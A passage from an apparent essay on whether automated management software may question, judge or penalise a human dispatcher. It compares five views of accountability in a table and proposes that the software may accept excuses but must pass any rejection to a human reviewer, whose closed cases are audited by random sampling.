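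Human involvement can also become a formality, as when a manager approves 300 suspensions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The Directive offers some protection against this by requiring that the staff who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to override them, and by barring platforms from punishing them for doing that job. A weakness of the Californian rule is that the human reviewer may corroborate the software's output using the same data that produced it. If the exchange's log gave the wrong closure time, C would wrongly find that H was late, and a reviewer who checked only the log would agree.

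### Asking, judging and penalising

Whether H should answer to C is three questions, because C could ask H for an account, judge the account, or penalise H. The five views of accountability permit different combinations of these acts. Most of their supporters don't discuss people answering to software, so the table extends their arguments to H's case.

| View | May C ask H? | May C judge H's account? | May C penalise H? |
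|---|---|---|---|
| A right to demand an explanation | Yes, on the carrier's behalf | Only as the carrier's representative | No. The exchange may impose a sanction, which software could carry out |
| A reporting structure for repairs | Yes, if H has accepted an agreement to report to C | C decides how to deal with the problem and not what H deserves | No, unless the organisation's norms allow it |
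| A skill each agent must have | Yes | Yes, if C can assess H's reasons | Yes in principle, though another remedy may be better |
| Proof of who broke the rules | Yes, for records | Yes, if the rule is precise and others can check the evidence | Most definitions leave penalties out |
| Only people and organisations can be accountable | Only as a tool for collecting information | No | No |

C may send the question under all five views, though they differ on who is really asking. They differ most on whether C may judge the reply. The two laws come closest to the sceptics on severe penalties, where a person must make the decision or at least share in it, but both let software evaluate workers.

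The evidence supports treating asking, judging and penalizing differently. Asking is fairly safe if the exchange limits the number of questions, and it may uncover lapses that nobody else would see. Software can also judge whether H met a 5-minute limit, but it has a much weaker claim to judge whether H had a good excuse. The riders' experience suggests that software should not impose a penalty before anyone has heard the excuse.

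The exchange could therefore let C accept H's excuse but not reject it. C would send H the two times and ask what happened. If C accepted the answer, it would close the case, and H would have lost only a few minutes. Otherwise, C would pass the question, the answer and the log to a person at the exchange who knows a dispatcher's work, and that person would decide whether H was at fault and what should follow. H might eventually learn which excuses C always accepts, so the same person should also check a random sample of the cases C closes.
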